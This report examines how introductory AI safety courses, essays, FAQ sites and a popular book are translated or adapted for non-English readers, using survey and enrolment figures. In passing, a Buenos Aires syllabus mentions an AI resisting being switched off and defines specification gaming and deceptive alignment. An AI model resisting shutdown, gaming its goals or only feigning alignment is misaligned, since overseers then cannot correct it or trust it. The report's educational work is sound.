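# Translating and adapting introductory AI safety materials for non-English audiences

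## What introductory AI safety materials are and why language matters

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Most people come to the subject through introductory material, meaning anything made for newcomers, such as a course, a video explainer, a site of frequently asked questions (FAQ), a reading list or a popular book. Most of this material is in English. Since the early 2020s, a fairly small number of translators, local groups and funders have worked to bring it into other languages. Some translate closely, some rework the material for local readers, and some write their own.

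AI safety has no precise boundary. AISafety.info's *What is AI safety?*, an entry on a FAQ site run by specialists and volunteers, divides the work into alignment (research on getting AI systems to do what people want), policy and governance (institutions that lead companies and governments to adopt good safety practices), and strategy and forecasting (models of how AI will develop and which actions would help). Some people also include outreach and education, which would make translating an introduction a kind of AI safety work. The term "AI safety" mostly refers to existential risk, meaning danger to humanity as a whole, but some writers extend it to harm from today's systems. English readers can usually tell from context which sense a writer means, but translators have to choose a word for it in their own language.

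### From first contact to working in the field

People enter AI safety by different routes, but a common one starts with light material and moves to more demanding material. A newcomer watches a video or reads an article, often by chance. Someone who wants more turns to a popular book or an FAQ site. One such site, AISafety.info, focuses on the danger that future AI systems able to outsmart people could cause human extinction by acting in ways their designers never intended. Its stated goal is to inform readers about that danger without promoting a particular policy. The next step may be a facilitated course, in which small groups discuss set readings each week with a trained leader. Some participants then apply for a job, or for a research programme in which they work on a project under an experienced researcher.

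English dominates at each of these steps. No count of materials by language seems to exist, so the evidence is indirect. Rose and Waldmann (2022), in *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*, wrote that much of the best material on AI safety and neighbouring subjects was available only in English or a few other world languages. They were writing for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest known funder of this translation work. *Translating everything with LLMs*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong about translation by large language models (LLMs), exaggerates when it describes the field's papers and essays as "all written in English". Its stronger evidence is a search for Wikipedia articles on AI alignment, which found none in Dutch, Hebrew, Malay, Italian, Turkish, Danish, Greek or Latvian.

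*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that research on language model safety also centres on English, and that the gap between English and other languages is growing. Even widely used languages with plenty of data receive little attention. The review looked at which languages researchers study, not which they write in. Still, a student who wants to know how safely a model behaves in Turkish will find less research than there is for English.

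A reader persuaded by a translated essay may still find few ways to act on it. Rose and Waldmann conceded that people who don't speak English have trouble getting involved in effective altruism (EA), partly because of where its jobs and events are. EA is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and its funders and groups paid for much of the early translation of AI safety material.

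When only the early steps are available in the local language, readers must switch to English to go further. Translations are still useful to people who can switch, even though they could arguably have started in English. People give their attention more readily to a text in their own language, a local newspaper can reprint it, and a discussion group that meets in Portuguese or Japanese can use it. But people who cannot switch have to stop where the translations end, and a translated video with no follow-up material in their language gives them little more than awareness of the problem.

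### How many people can read English well

The case for translation depends heavily on how many people know English well, and nobody has measured that well across the world. The best primary figure is for the European Union and comes from the European Commission's *Europeans and their languages* (2024), a survey of 26,523 people aged 15 and over in all 27 member states, conducted in September and October 2023. In it, 47% said they speak English as a foreign language well enough to hold a conversation. Of those, 27% rated their English as very good, 43% as good and 27% as basic. This means that about a third of people in the EU have learned English and consider theirs better than basic. languageknowledge.eu's *English in Europe*, which draws on the same survey, adds native speakers and arrives at 36%.

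The share of people who can converse in English as a foreign language varies widely around the average. It is 93% in the Netherlands, 90% in Sweden, 65% in Germany, 40% in France, 38% in Spain, 33% in Italy, 27% in Poland and 25% in Romania, so an argument about translation that holds for Dutch may not hold for Polish.

These figures are people's ratings of their own conversational ability, and their reading ability is probably somewhat higher. Les News Eco's *Le baromètre du niveau d'anglais à travers le monde* (2026) carries a press release from EF, a language-school company, which draws on data from 2.3 million adults in 117 countries and regions. Speaking was their weakest skill, and in France the average speaking score was 81 points below the reading score. EF has a commercial interest in the subject, and its average scores can't be converted into a share of the population, so its results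 suggest only the direction of the error in the European figure.

People who can read English also don't necessarily do so. Among Europeans who speak a foreign language, the European Commission found that 44% regularly use their main one on the internet and 39% use it for films, television or radio, but only 28% read books, newspapers or magazines in it. Those readers make up roughly one in six of all Europeans, and some of them read in a language other than English. The share of foreign-language speakers who read this way is 55% in Sweden and 11% in Poland. Many people who would watch an English video would probably not read an English book, which matters for introductions to AI safety that start with videos and soon move on to long readings.

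Outside Europe, the numbers are cruder. *The most spoken languages worldwide* (Wanyoike, 2026) counts 1.52 billion English speakers as of 2025. That is less than a fifth of the world's population, and the count doesn't measure how many of them could follow an argument about AI. Better data on teenagers are coming. According to the OECD's *What is PISA?*, 22 countries and economies tested their students' English for the first time in the 2025 round of PISA, the organisation's international assessment of 15-year-olds. The OECD (2026) plans to release those results in April 2027.

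### Literal translation, localization and local originals

The source text is the original work, usually in English, that a translator starts from. For example, a passage in an English introduction to effective altruism says that the United States spends around $8 billion a year on preventing pandemics, compared with around $280 billion on counterterrorism, and links to a page in English.

A literal translation changes the wording, examples and structure of the source text as little as possible. A literal Polish version would keep the dollar amounts and the link. Its reader would get a faithful account of the American budget, but the link might not be useful to them.

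Localization is translation plus changes to examples, links, tone, graphics or structure to suit readers in a given place. A Polish editor localizing the passage would look up what Poland or the EU spends, give those sums in złoty or euros, and link to a Polish page or else summarise the English one in a sentence.

A local original is introductory material that someone writes from scratch in the local language. Its author would have started from something other than the American budget, perhaps an epidemic that readers remember. Todd (2018), in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, illustrated the idea by asking what William MacAskill, the Scottish philosopher who helped to found the movement, would have written if he had been Chinese.

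In practice these overlap, and even a translator who means to stay literal has to make choices. German has a formal and an informal word for "you", and readers may complain that the formal one is stand-offish or the informal one unprofessional. A sentence that tells readers they are rich by global standards may be true of most people who read it in English but false of many who read it in translation. An accurate translation can also read badly. *Translating everything with LLMs* describes showing a machine translation to a Greek friend, who found it accurate but said that no Greek person would write that way.

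Technical terms are also hard to translate, so translators use a glossary, an agreed list of translations, to keep texts consistent. For example, the language model translated "alignment" into Polish as *wyrównanie*, which suggests levelling a surface or settling an account. Polish members of the EA community had already debated the term and settled on *dostosowywanie*, which roughly means making something suitable for a purpose.

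In dubbing, voice actors replace a video's speech with speech in another language, while auto-dubbing uses software to do this. Uptake is how many people find, use and finish a work, and what they do afterwards. It needs separate evidence, because a translation can be complete, accurate and freely available and still have almost no readers.

### Who the materials are for

Members of the general public need something short that reads naturally and turns up when they search in their own language. Many of them now hear about AI risk only if someone local passes it on. For example, a contributor to *Why haven't we auto-translated all AI alignment content?*, a LessWrong discussion, said that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, reached Dutch readers through a local writer's summary and Spanish readers through the *New York Times*'s translation of its own coverage.

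It is debatable whether informing the public everywhere does much good. The person who started that discussion argued that Lithuanians, for example, cannot pressure the politicians able to slow the AI race. *Translating everything with LLMs* replies that the EU is passing major legislation on AI and that several choke points in the supply of computer chips are outside the English-speaking world. The reply seems stronger, at least for Europe, since Lithuania is in the EU and its voters have a small say in that legislation.

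Style matters less and precision more to students who may enter the field, because they will build on what they read. Participants in the LessWrong discussion worried that translation would garble the subtle points on which technical arguments depend, and agreed that this would hurt a young researcher trying to understand an article in depth. An ordinary reader would lose less. Students are also the group most likely to manage in English. According to languageknowledge.eu, 56% of Europeans aged 15 to 34 speak it well, compared with 36% across all ages. Students often need an introduction that gives the English term in parentheses beside the translated one, so that they can follow the literature later. A course text for them can stay close to its source.

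Briefings for officials and journalists have few readers, but those readers have little time and repeat what they read to many other people, so a badly chosen word can spread. They want a briefing to cover local law and institutions and to use terms that they can quote without explanation. The lack of a shared vocabulary can also mislead them. A Polish government document, for example, translated "alignment" as *wychowywanie*, a word for bringing up a child. A civil servant who knew that term could read the EA community's texts without realising that they dealt with the same problem.

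### An outline of dates

In March 2018 Todd, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, advised delaying most translation of effective altruism material, especially into Chinese. Paid work on a larger scale began in August 2022, when Rose and Waldmann of Open Philanthropy invited bilingual people to translate web content themselves or supervise professionals. The call covered effective altruism and global catastrophic risks, including AI safety. In November 2023 the funder stopped making part-time grants and began looking for full-time translation teams. From about 2025 language models lowered the cost of a first draft. *Translating everything with LLMs* describes using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to translate one long essay into 17 languages for about $45. More recently, rosereader's *Democratising access to the world's best ideas* describes a project that has used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to translate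 writing on AI into major languages, with people reviewing the results.

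## Courses and study groups in other languages

Organisers can change the language of one part of a facilitated course without changing the others. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, one of the English courses that other groups copy, has the usual format. Each week participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then join about eight other people on a two-hour video call, where an AI safety specialist leads the discussion. The part-time version takes six weeks, and an intensive version covers the same 30 hours in six days. Many courses also award a certificate to people who attend regularly and finish a project.

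### Which parts change language

Readings usually stay in English. They are the longest part of a course, and in technical courses many are research papers. In *AI Safety Fundamentals*, for example, a course at the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), participants meet to discuss the readings and videos from BlueDot's course. The organisers ask for a good level of English, so they don't have to translate anything.

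There is little evidence that anyone translates exercises separately. In technical courses, many are programming tasks, which are mostly code. Facilitators can translate short written questions on the spot, and participants may not attempt the exercises at all. In a student group at the University of Buenos Aires, most people read the material before each session, but almost nobody did the exercises. The organisers started dividing the group at the beginning of the session so that people who had prepared could go straight to open questions while the rest heard a summary.

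Discussion is the easiest part to change, since switching languages costs nothing when everyone in the group shares one. But the facilitator has to read the material in English and then lead a conversation about it in another language, and some terms may have no settled translation. *AI Safety Courses*, a web page by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) for people who want to start a course, offers free guides for facilitators and instructors, but no choice of language for them.

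Who recognises a certificate probably matters more than what language it is in. CeSIA issues certificates jointly with local organisers, typically to people who attend at least 80% of sessions, read the textbook, take part in discussions and submit a final project. BAISH requires participants to attend seven of its nine discussion sessions and complete a project. A university can also give academic credit, as the University of Buenos Aires does for one of the courses below.

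As one would expect, some courses have moved discussion into the local language first and kept the readings in English, but one of the best-known programmes did the reverse.

### The English courses that others copy

BlueDot Impact has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, though it gives no breakdown by country or language. Its influence extends further because other organisers reuse its syllabus. According to an estimate in a newer textbook's funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects, most AI safety courses in the world had BlueDot's syllabus at their core. The organiser of VTT's *AI Governance Seminar 2025, Helsinki*, for example, followed its structure in a two-month course. BlueDot offers no choice of language where it advertises its technical course, so there is probably no official translation, though local groups may have translated parts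 of it for their own use.

The newer textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, is based on a French university course. *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* (Dana, Ségerie and Berthet) describes how a French non-profit adapted BlueDot's English-language curriculum into the Turing Seminar, a course of ten two-hour sessions. CeSIA, which grew out of that work, put the lectures on YouTube in French and began turning the course into a textbook in English. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Atlas* (2025), a directory entry last modified in July 2026, lists English as the textbook's only language, so the lectures are the closest thing to an official French version.

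The Atlas is probably the easier of the two to translate. Its writers complained that existing courses relied on links to scattered blog posts and papers, which assumed background knowledge and used several names for the same idea. One writer had joined or facilitated five cohorts that followed BlueDot's syllabus. Half the participants tended to drop out by the fourth week, and only two or three of the original 10 to 12 still came regularly by the last week. Their most common complaints were that they couldn't keep up with the reading and that it took much longer than advertised. Keeping up would presumably be even harder for someone reading in a second language.

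A translator working from a list of links would have to handle the differing vocabularies of dozens of authors and would probably need permission from many of them. CeSIA's *AI Safety Atlas* is a single open-source work with consistent definitions. It also includes videos, interactive exercises and discussion guides, so a full translation would cover most of what a facilitator needs.

CeSIA's *Impact* reports more than 1,000 students reached directly and projects 7,300 independent readers a year. Neither figure measures how many people used the book in a course held in another language. There is at least some evidence of demand from such courses. Groups in Germany and Russia were already using the unfinished draft, which the writers learned when those groups wrote to thank them.

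### AI Safety Collab

Small groups often lack the time to run a whole course. AI Safety Collab, a project of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), does much of the work for them. As ENAIS, Lili and Dennis explained in *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (2025), a central team handles applications and scheduling, provides the online workspace and trains facilitators. Local groups advertise the course and look for facilitators, and can hold meetings in person if they like.

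AI Safety Türkiye's newsletter advertised the summer 2025 round as an eight-week programme with a choice of two tracks, one on governance that followed BlueDot's curriculum and one on alignment that followed the Atlas. The winter 2026 round was shorter, with an orientation week and four weeks of discussion in groups of five to ten, using the Atlas. ENAIS and colleagues reported a completion rate of 54% for recent cohorts and an average satisfaction score of 9.5 out of 10. They did not define completion or say how many people either figure was based on.

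The best detailed data come from Germany. AIS Collab Germany reported that 118 people applied for the winter 2023 course, 63 attended at least one session and 30 completed it. In summer 2024, 83 people applied, 60 attended and 38 completed the course. The completion rate among those who started was 48% in the first round and 63% in the second, or 55% overall, very close to the figure ENAIS later gave.

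Completing the course required little beyond attendance, and perhaps not even attendance to the end. In summer 2024 about 48% of participants came to the last sessions, but the organisers counted more than that as successful. Participants submitted fewer than five projects in the first round and two in the second. Still, 40% to 48% of participants stayed until the end, a higher share than the two or three out of a dozen that the Atlas writer remembered.

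The same organisers asked participants whether they would have engaged with AI safety without the course. About half said no in winter 2023, and about a quarter said no in summer 2024. But only around 18 people answered the first survey and around eight the second, so the later figure may represent two people. About a quarter in each round said they were interested in a career in the field.

The German report is less helpful on language because the organisers did not record whether groups spoke German or English. They planned to add readings on German and EU governance, which would localize the material but not necessarily translate it. They also recommended forming groups by shared time slots, which makes sense for attendance but could easily produce groups whose only common language is English.

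This became more likely as the course grew. In spring 2025, 372 people applied and 236 joined groups. The most common cities were London (32 people), Paris (15), Berlin (12) and Moscow (10). The organisers left the completion figures for that round blank. Publicity for the Better Futures Fellowship, a newer course on a related subject, gives a later total of 2,361 applicants and over 1,000 participants across 11 runs of various AI safety courses. These apparently include Collab's, but the total isn't broken down by language either.

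Collab announced a part-time, online Spanish-language cohort for February and March 2026, with one facilitator in Mexico and one in Spain. It was open to Spanish speakers anywhere, and Collab planned to cover AI capabilities, risks, strategies and governance entirely in Spanish. Those topics closely match the Atlas's, which Collab used that winter, so participants may have read in English and talked in Spanish, unless the facilitators translated the chapters or found other texts. No results seem to be public. If the Spanish group had the same syllabus as the English ones, comparing their completion rates would be a fair test of whether people are more likely to finish a course in their own language.

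### Four courses in Buenos Aires

Buenos Aires has had several courses in a few years, with different arrangements for language. In 2023 the organiser of a computer science school at the University of Buenos Aires asked for proposals for a 15-hour introduction to AI safety. The call, *Seeking submissions for short AI safety course proposals*, offered to cover visiting lecturers' travel, in the hope of drawing promising local students into the field.

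In February 2024 the University of Buenos Aires' science faculty approved a much longer course, with 64 hours of postgraduate teaching on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities rather than a single specialty. Few local courses in any language have such formal standing. *Resolución Consejo Directivo* (2024) lets doctoral students earn up to three points towards their degree, and it allows the course to run for five years without fresh approval if its programme, hours and fee stay the same.

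Abriola's *Fundamentos modernos de Artificial General Intelligence Safety* sets out its syllabus in Spanish, from neural networks to the problem of switching off an AI that has reasons to resist, and on to regulation. All ten items on the reading list are in English, including Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and several technical papers. The syllabus also leaves some terms in English, such as "AGI safety" in the title and "specification gaming", which means meeting the letter of a goal while missing its purpose. It translates "deceptive alignment", where an AI only appears to share its designers' goals, once as *alineación engañosa* and once as *alineamiento engañoso*. A newcomer who doesn't know the English term might think these are two different ideas.

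The other two courses in the city are less formal and closer to their English models. BAISH keeps BlueDot's readings and adds 13 weekly meetings of two and a half hours, four of them for a personal project with a mentor. Its website has English and Spanish versions, but the organisers do not specify the language of the meetings. Boske's *Safe AI Buenos Aires Course Spring 2025* combined BlueDot's governance readings with the Atlas's alignment chapters over eight weeks. Its languages were advertised as "English + additional language support", which could mean anything from a bilingual facilitator to translated notes.

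### How ML4Good moved from French to English

ML4Good is a free residential bootcamp that teaches the technical basics of machine learning alongside AI safety. EffiSciences, the French non-profit behind it, intended the first camp for French speakers, but much of the material was in English. EffiSciences wrote a leaflet for another early camp, *ML for Good*, in French, but gave the daily programme in English and explained that most of the content would be in English too.

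By mid-2023 Dana and colleagues were so impressed by international applicants that they recommended holding camps in English and opening them to people from other countries. ML4Good (2026) advertised three camps in France and one in Britain, all in English. According to its application form, ML4Good also used English for teaching and conversation at an April 2025 camp in Colombia, although that camp was for people living in Latin America.

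The language of the Brazilian camp in July 2024 is less clear. ML4Good and its partner Condor Initiative advertised it in English to people in Brazil and surrounding countries. Most of the surrounding countries are Spanish-speaking, so English may have been the obvious compromise.

EffiSciences had good reasons for the change. Its founders believed most of their impact would come from a very small number of exceptional people, and recruiting in several countries gave them more applicants to choose from. By their own count, 16 of the 36 participants in the first two French camps became highly involved in AI safety. Segerie, who designed the curriculum, says the programme has since run more than 20 times elsewhere. This expansion would have been slower if every camp had needed teachers and materials in a different language.

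Introductory training is still offered in French, while more demanding training is in English. EffiSciences condensed its university seminar into one-day sessions and published the slides and videos in French. A total of 45 students attended three of these sessions.

An English-language camp can also lead to local courses. CeSIA credits the Brazilian camp with starting or reviving four groups in Latin America. One participant, Eitan, went home to Argentina and ran a 12-week course at the University of Buenos Aires, in a community that soon had more than 20 active members. Bilingual graduates like Eitan are the most able to lead discussions in their own language, even if they learned the subject in English.

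### Indonesian, Turkish, Russian and Mexican groups

Local organisers often leave the language of a course out of their announcements. AI Safety Indonesia's *Batch 01* was the first in a series of remote certificate courses for Indonesians. AI safety scholars from Stanford University taught it, and people from industry gave guest lectures. The lectures were probably in English, so organisers could have added interpretation or a discussion in Indonesian.

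AI Safety Türkiye's *Events* lists two runs of a five-week introduction to AI governance, based on readings and discussion. According to *A Turkish voice for the global AI safety and governance dialogue*, the group publishes long articles in Turkish and has sent out 22 issues of a monthly newsletter. But it doesn't specify the language of the course or its readings.

A Russian-speaking group called Paperclip Minimizers has run an eight-week course through AI Safety Collab, using the Atlas. Its members presumably discussed the English text in Russian. A facilitator in Moscow wrote to thank the Atlas's writers, calling the texts a lifesaver. This is only one message, but it suggests that a clear English textbook can help a group that holds its discussions in another language.

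Polanco and Chan's *Español AI Safety guide for true beginners by true begginers* describes how members of a university group in Mérida, Mexico, worked from ARENA 3.0, a demanding English course for research engineers, and felt overwhelmed by the number of unfamiliar concepts. They responded with a short guide in Spanish, which explains how a language model breaks up text and uses examples such as TikTok recommendations and the stop announcements on local buses. The students needed an easier starting point, and translating ARENA would probably have left them with much the same problem, since they blamed the concepts for their trouble and did not complain about the English.

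Other Spanish speakers do complain about the lack of translations. *Starting a Spanish-language AI safety newsletter* (2026) describes finding very little rigorous material in Spanish and notes that many foundational texts still had no official Spanish version.

### Does discussion change language first?

The table shows what is known about each course. "Probably" marks an inference from the audience or syllabus where the organisers did not specify the detail.

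| Course | Teaching and discussion | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Collab, Spanish cohort (2026) | Spanish | Not stated |
| Abriola, University of Buenos Aires (2024) | Probably Spanish | English |
| BAISH, Buenos Aires | Not stated | English |
| Boske, Buenos Aires (2025) | English, with some support in other languages | Probably English |
| Paperclip Minimizers | Probably Russian | Probably English |
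| Early ML4Good camps, France | Probably French | Mostly English |
| ML4Good, Brazil (2024) | Not stated | Not stated |
| ML4Good, Colombia (2025) | English | Probably English |
| AI Safety Indonesia | Probably English | Not stated |
| AI Safety Türkiye | Not stated | Not stated |

The evidence moderately supports the expected pattern. None of these courses is known to have translated its readings while keeping the discussion in English, and at least three probably kept the readings in English while holding the discussion in another language. However, the table has too many gaps for a firm conclusion, and ML4Good shows that discussion can move back into English. The mix of participants seems to matter most. A group of Russian speakers will tend to speak Russian, whereas a camp that recruits across a continent needs a common language.

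A course with discussions in Spanish and readings in English mainly helps students who already read English. They can ask questions, admit confusion or argue a point more easily, and they get practice in explaining the subject to others at home. People who can't read English need translated readings or original material written locally.

### Translated courses in neighbouring subjects

Some courses outside AI safety translate much more. Mila, a Canadian research institute, scheduled its *Summer School in Responsible AI and Human Rights* for May 2026 in Mexico City, with 40 places for people with at least some background in AI or a relevant profession. Sessions were to be in French or English, with resources in both languages and translation tools for people who did not know both well. The organisers also expected to hold some sessions in Spanish, the language of the host city, with translation.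 Participants in a school like this don't all need to share a language, but the organisers have to prepare resources in two languages for a fairly small group.

Self-paced courses are simpler because they have no live discussion. Google Cloud offers a course in Turkish on AI privacy and safety through Coursera, with two assignments and a certificate. It covers techniques for protecting data and models, a narrower subject than the dangers of advanced AI. A Turkish speaker can take it without finding a facilitator or waiting for a group to form, but misses the weekly discussion, which AI safety groups have generally treated as the centre of a course.

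Translating a course also commits someone to updating it. Code.org, a non-profit that teaches computer science to schoolchildren, offers courses in 28 languages and regional variants besides English. In *Explore Code.org in Your Language*, it announced it would stop supporting nine others for one of its main courses, including Vietnamese, Urdu and Romanian, to keep quality consistent and update the rest faster. AI safety changes faster than introductory programming, and a syllabus can look dated within a year or two. A small group that translated the whole Atlas would face the same choice with far fewer people.

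## FAQ sites, reading lists, essays and books

A short web essay is the easiest introduction to translate because it usually has a single author who can give permission, and one translator can finish it in days. An FAQ site is harder because it may have hundreds of linked pages that keep changing. Books stay the same once they are in print, but a publisher usually controls the rights, and a local group can't publish its own edition without buying them.

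### Essays

Permission for an essay is often informal. rosereader, the project that translates with GPT-5.2, includes "Something Big Is Happening", which Matt Shumer wrote in February 2026 as a personal note to people outside the technology industry. The project credits the original authors, offers to take down anything that causes a problem, and invites authors to keep the translated copies, but few book publishers would accept such terms.

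Volunteers were translating essays long before funders offered grants for it. On LessWrong, a user called komponisto created a list of their work, *Translations Into Other Languages*. Users added German and Slovak translations in 2014 and several Polish ones in May and June 2015. They made only three changes between 2016 and 2022, a few more in January 2023, and the last in February 2023. The list apparently grew when someone who spoke the language had spare time. Much of what LessWrong's volunteers translated had little to do with AI, such as "How to Be Happy", one of the essays added in Polish.

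Grants made translation work steadier. EA France used Open Philanthropy money to hire professional translators for 16 articles, about 67,000 words in all, and volunteers from the French community reviewed the results, according to *EA content in French*. *Introducing EA in Arabic* reports that the EA in Arabic team, which also had an Open Philanthropy grant, translated about 647,000 words in the six months to February 2024, nearly ten times the French total. Both projects covered effective altruism in general, so neither figure measures AI safety translation.

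Translations of even short texts can go out of date. 80,000 Hours' *Translations of our content* lists volunteers' translations of its articles and warns that some may lag behind the English versions, which the organisation updates often. The list includes an overview of AI risk in Portuguese, German and Italian. The German version dates from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, so unless someone has revised it since, it describes AI systems very different from those its readers now use. The list includes a Spanish translation of a review of careers in technical AI safety research, but not of the overview.

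*Translations*, an account of volunteer work in Portuguese, suggests that the basic shortage of good EA material in that language may be over, but predicts that the shortage will return with each new topic, such as AI.

### Which texts translators chose

The best record of early choices about what to translate is a shared spreadsheet that Eli Rose started at Open Philanthropy in 2022 to help translators coordinate. It lists texts in rows and languages in columns, with notes on who has translated what. The spreadsheet accompanied the call for translators, in which Open Philanthropy expressed interest in books, papers, podcasts and videos as well as blog posts. Rose warned that the spreadsheet was very incomplete and that a listed translation might not be good.

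Most of the texts are about effective altruism or careers. There are 14 under "EA fundamentals" and 28 from 80,000 Hours, but only 11 under "AI". Each text has a space for each of 15 languages, and contributors filled in only 18 of the 165 spaces for the AI texts. A TED talk by William MacAskill has subtitles in 12 languages, while Tim Urban's popular essay on superintelligence, from the blog *Wait But Why*, has one entry, for an unpublished Portuguese translation. The two are not fully comparable, because TED has its own volunteers who subtitle talks.

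The AI section looks even thinner on closer reading. Three of its 18 entries are for Wikipedia articles. The rest are for translations that were still in progress, awaiting publication or stored in shared folders, where a newcomer searching the web would be unlikely to find them. One of these folders holds a translation of the alignment curriculum from AI Safety Fundamentals, the course BlueDot Impact popularized, and people had begun translating it into two other languages. So some course readings were available in languages other than English, at least as drafts, to people who knew whom to ask.

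Several of the AI texts are also odd choices for beginners, such as a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI will overtake people, and a discussion of "biological anchors", a method of forecasting advanced AI from comparisons with the brain. The translators may have been thinking of students already in local groups. The general overview of AI risk from 80,000 Hours would suit a newcomer better. It also reached more languages, with finished or unfinished translations in five.

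The spreadsheet has columns for Vietnamese, Persian and Serbian, but none for Chinese, Hindi or Indonesian. Rose cautioned that translations might exist in languages without a column. Todd's advice against rushing may have contributed to the lack of a Chinese column, but this is a guess.

### Tlön's collections

A reader who follows the links in a translated essay will usually land on a page in English. Tlön, an organisation that translates writing on effective altruism, existential risk and global priorities research, tries to solve this by building whole collections of translations. Its director, Stafforini, lives in Buenos Aires, and its first large collection was in Spanish.

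Stafforini's *Announcing altruismoeficaz.net* (2025) describes a Spanish-language site with more than 650,000 translated words. Open Philanthropy paid for most of the translation. The site contains the *EA Handbook*, dozens of other well-known essays, and hundreds of short encyclopedia entries. Each essay has tags that link to these entries, so someone who meets the phrase "existential risk" for the first time can look it up in Spanish. This matters when no other Spanish introduction to the idea exists.

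The site handles references similarly. Editors replace each citation in the English text with a code, which the software uses to find the details of the work. If a Spanish translation of the work exists, the software cites it automatically. An essay that cited five English articles when Tlön first published it may later cite Spanish translations of two or three of them, without anyone editing it again.

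Every page also has an audio version. Tlön tried five text-to-speech services and chose ElevenLabs. It cost about ten times as much as the next best, Microsoft's, but Microsoft's mispronounced some Spanish words. The Argentine voice actor Martin Wullich narrated a few of the essays, but Tlön decided that human narrators were no longer worth the extra money and organisation. Audio could help with a problem raised in the European language survey, that many people who listen to things online don't read long texts.

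In March 2025 Tlön intended to add two to four articles a month and to translate important new pieces within a week of their publication in English. It was also adapting its software for Arabic, French, Italian, Korean and Japanese. By early 2026 it offered collections in Spanish, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Turkish, and was preparing others in Arabic, French, Chinese and Serbian.

Most of this material is about effective altruism, and one of Tlön's separate projects is a Spanish translation of an online textbook on utilitarianism. Tlön's plans focus more on AI and include *AI 2027* in Spanish, French and Italian, and the online appendices of a popular book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in Italian, Russian and Spanish.

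This mix may explain why *Starting a Spanish-language AI safety newsletter* reports finding so little in Spanish, even after Tlön had published its large collection. People searching for AI safety may also not think to look on a site called *Altruismo Eficaz*.

### AISafety.info

When AISafety.info first invited feedback from LessWrong and the EA Forum, it had 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft. Small teams of paid editors had worked on the answers in two three-month rounds, with help from volunteers. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, came up with the idea for the site. Its mascot and chatbot are called Stampy.

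Stampy is apparently still only in English. In an appeal for donations, *Keep Stampy Alive*, the team offered to translate "the best AI safety articles" if it had more money. It did not say which languages it would translate into, or whether it meant its own answers or articles from elsewhere. At the time, the team had a skeleton crew and had committed only to finishing projects it had already started.

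Translating the answers would be harder than their length suggests. If a Turkish group translated the 50 most useful ones, many of their links would still lead to English answers, and someone would have to notice whenever an editor improved an English answer and update the Turkish one. The group would also have to decide how to handle drafts as they went online. Translated essays can also become outdated, but most essays don't change after publication, whereas people expect an FAQ site to be current.

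AISafety.info's chatbot could probably answer a Turkish speaker in Turkish without anyone having translated a page, because current language models can write in dozens of languages. The site's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* explains that the software searches a selected set of articles and blog posts for passages relevant to a question, then has a language model summarize them. The site shows the summary with links to the sources. But AISafety.info warns that the chatbot sometimes makes things up and advises users to check the sources when in doubt, which a reader who doesn't know English can't easily do.

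### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Little, Brown published the English edition on 16 September 2025. The translations are unusually informative because the project included both a commercial book and a large website, and the two needed quite different arrangements.

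Foreign publishers that buy the rights to the book also take on its translation, so MIRI did not have to organise that. yams's *Call for Translators* (2025), posted two months before the English edition came out, asked for help translating the supplementary online material, which MIRI expected to run to between 150,000 and 300,000 words. Even the lower figure is more than twice the number of words EA France translated with its grant.

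The call covered Italian, Spanish, Dutch, Korean, Mandarin, Vietnamese, Russian and Bulgarian. MIRI wanted professional translators and fluent speakers who could act as second readers. It was willing to pay but would also accept qualified volunteers. It had considered commercial translation services, but the length of the text, the number of languages and the tight schedule made them more expensive and less useful than usual. MIRI warned that some translations might come out later than the printed book and that it might skip some languages.

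One reader asked why MIRI wanted a Dutch version, since almost every well-educated Dutch speaker reads English well. Another replied that many of them still find reading a whole book in English a chore. MIRI wanted a complete set, but it also wanted more links in the Dutch book. The printed book has QR codes that lead to the website, and foreign publishers would not print codes for a site in English. MIRI admitted that Dutch and Bulgarian would probably be lower priorities if it had to drop any languages.

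Others asked why MIRI needed human translators when language models could translate. MIRI replied that subtle arguments are difficult to translate accurately, and that it didn't want to send thousands of readers to hundreds of pages it could not confirm it agreed with. It let professionals use language models to speed up their work, as long as several skilled people compared the translation with the original.

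This seems a reasonable position for an organisation whose name is on the text. The quality of machine translation is only part of the issue. MIRI's staff presumably couldn't judge a human translator's Bulgarian either, which is why there were second readers. *Translating everything with LLMs* shows the kind of mistake they might catch. Its test essay explains AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, one for each letter. In Dutch and Polish, the model translated "generality" with words that don't begin with G, so the terms no longer spelled AGI. A Polish reader noticed that the model had changed the acronym to "A-O-I" and thought it should have related this to the English one.

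In March 2026, MIRI (2026) announced that three of the printed editions were already available and gave dates for three more. By the end of June, readers could buy the book in seven languages besides English, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026).

| Language | In the 2025 call for help with online material? | Printed edition, as of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Yes | Out by mid-March 2026 |
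| Italian | Yes | Out by mid-March 2026 |
| Bulgarian | Yes | Out by mid-March 2026 |
| Dutch | Yes | Out; release date 24 March 2026 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | No | Out; release date 2 April 2026 |
| Japanese | No | Out; release date 22 April 2026 |
| Korean | Yes | Out by the end of June 2026 |
| Mandarin | Yes | Expected later in 2026 |
| German | No | Expected later in 2026 |
| Vietnamese | Yes | No date announced |
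| Russian | Yes | No date announced |

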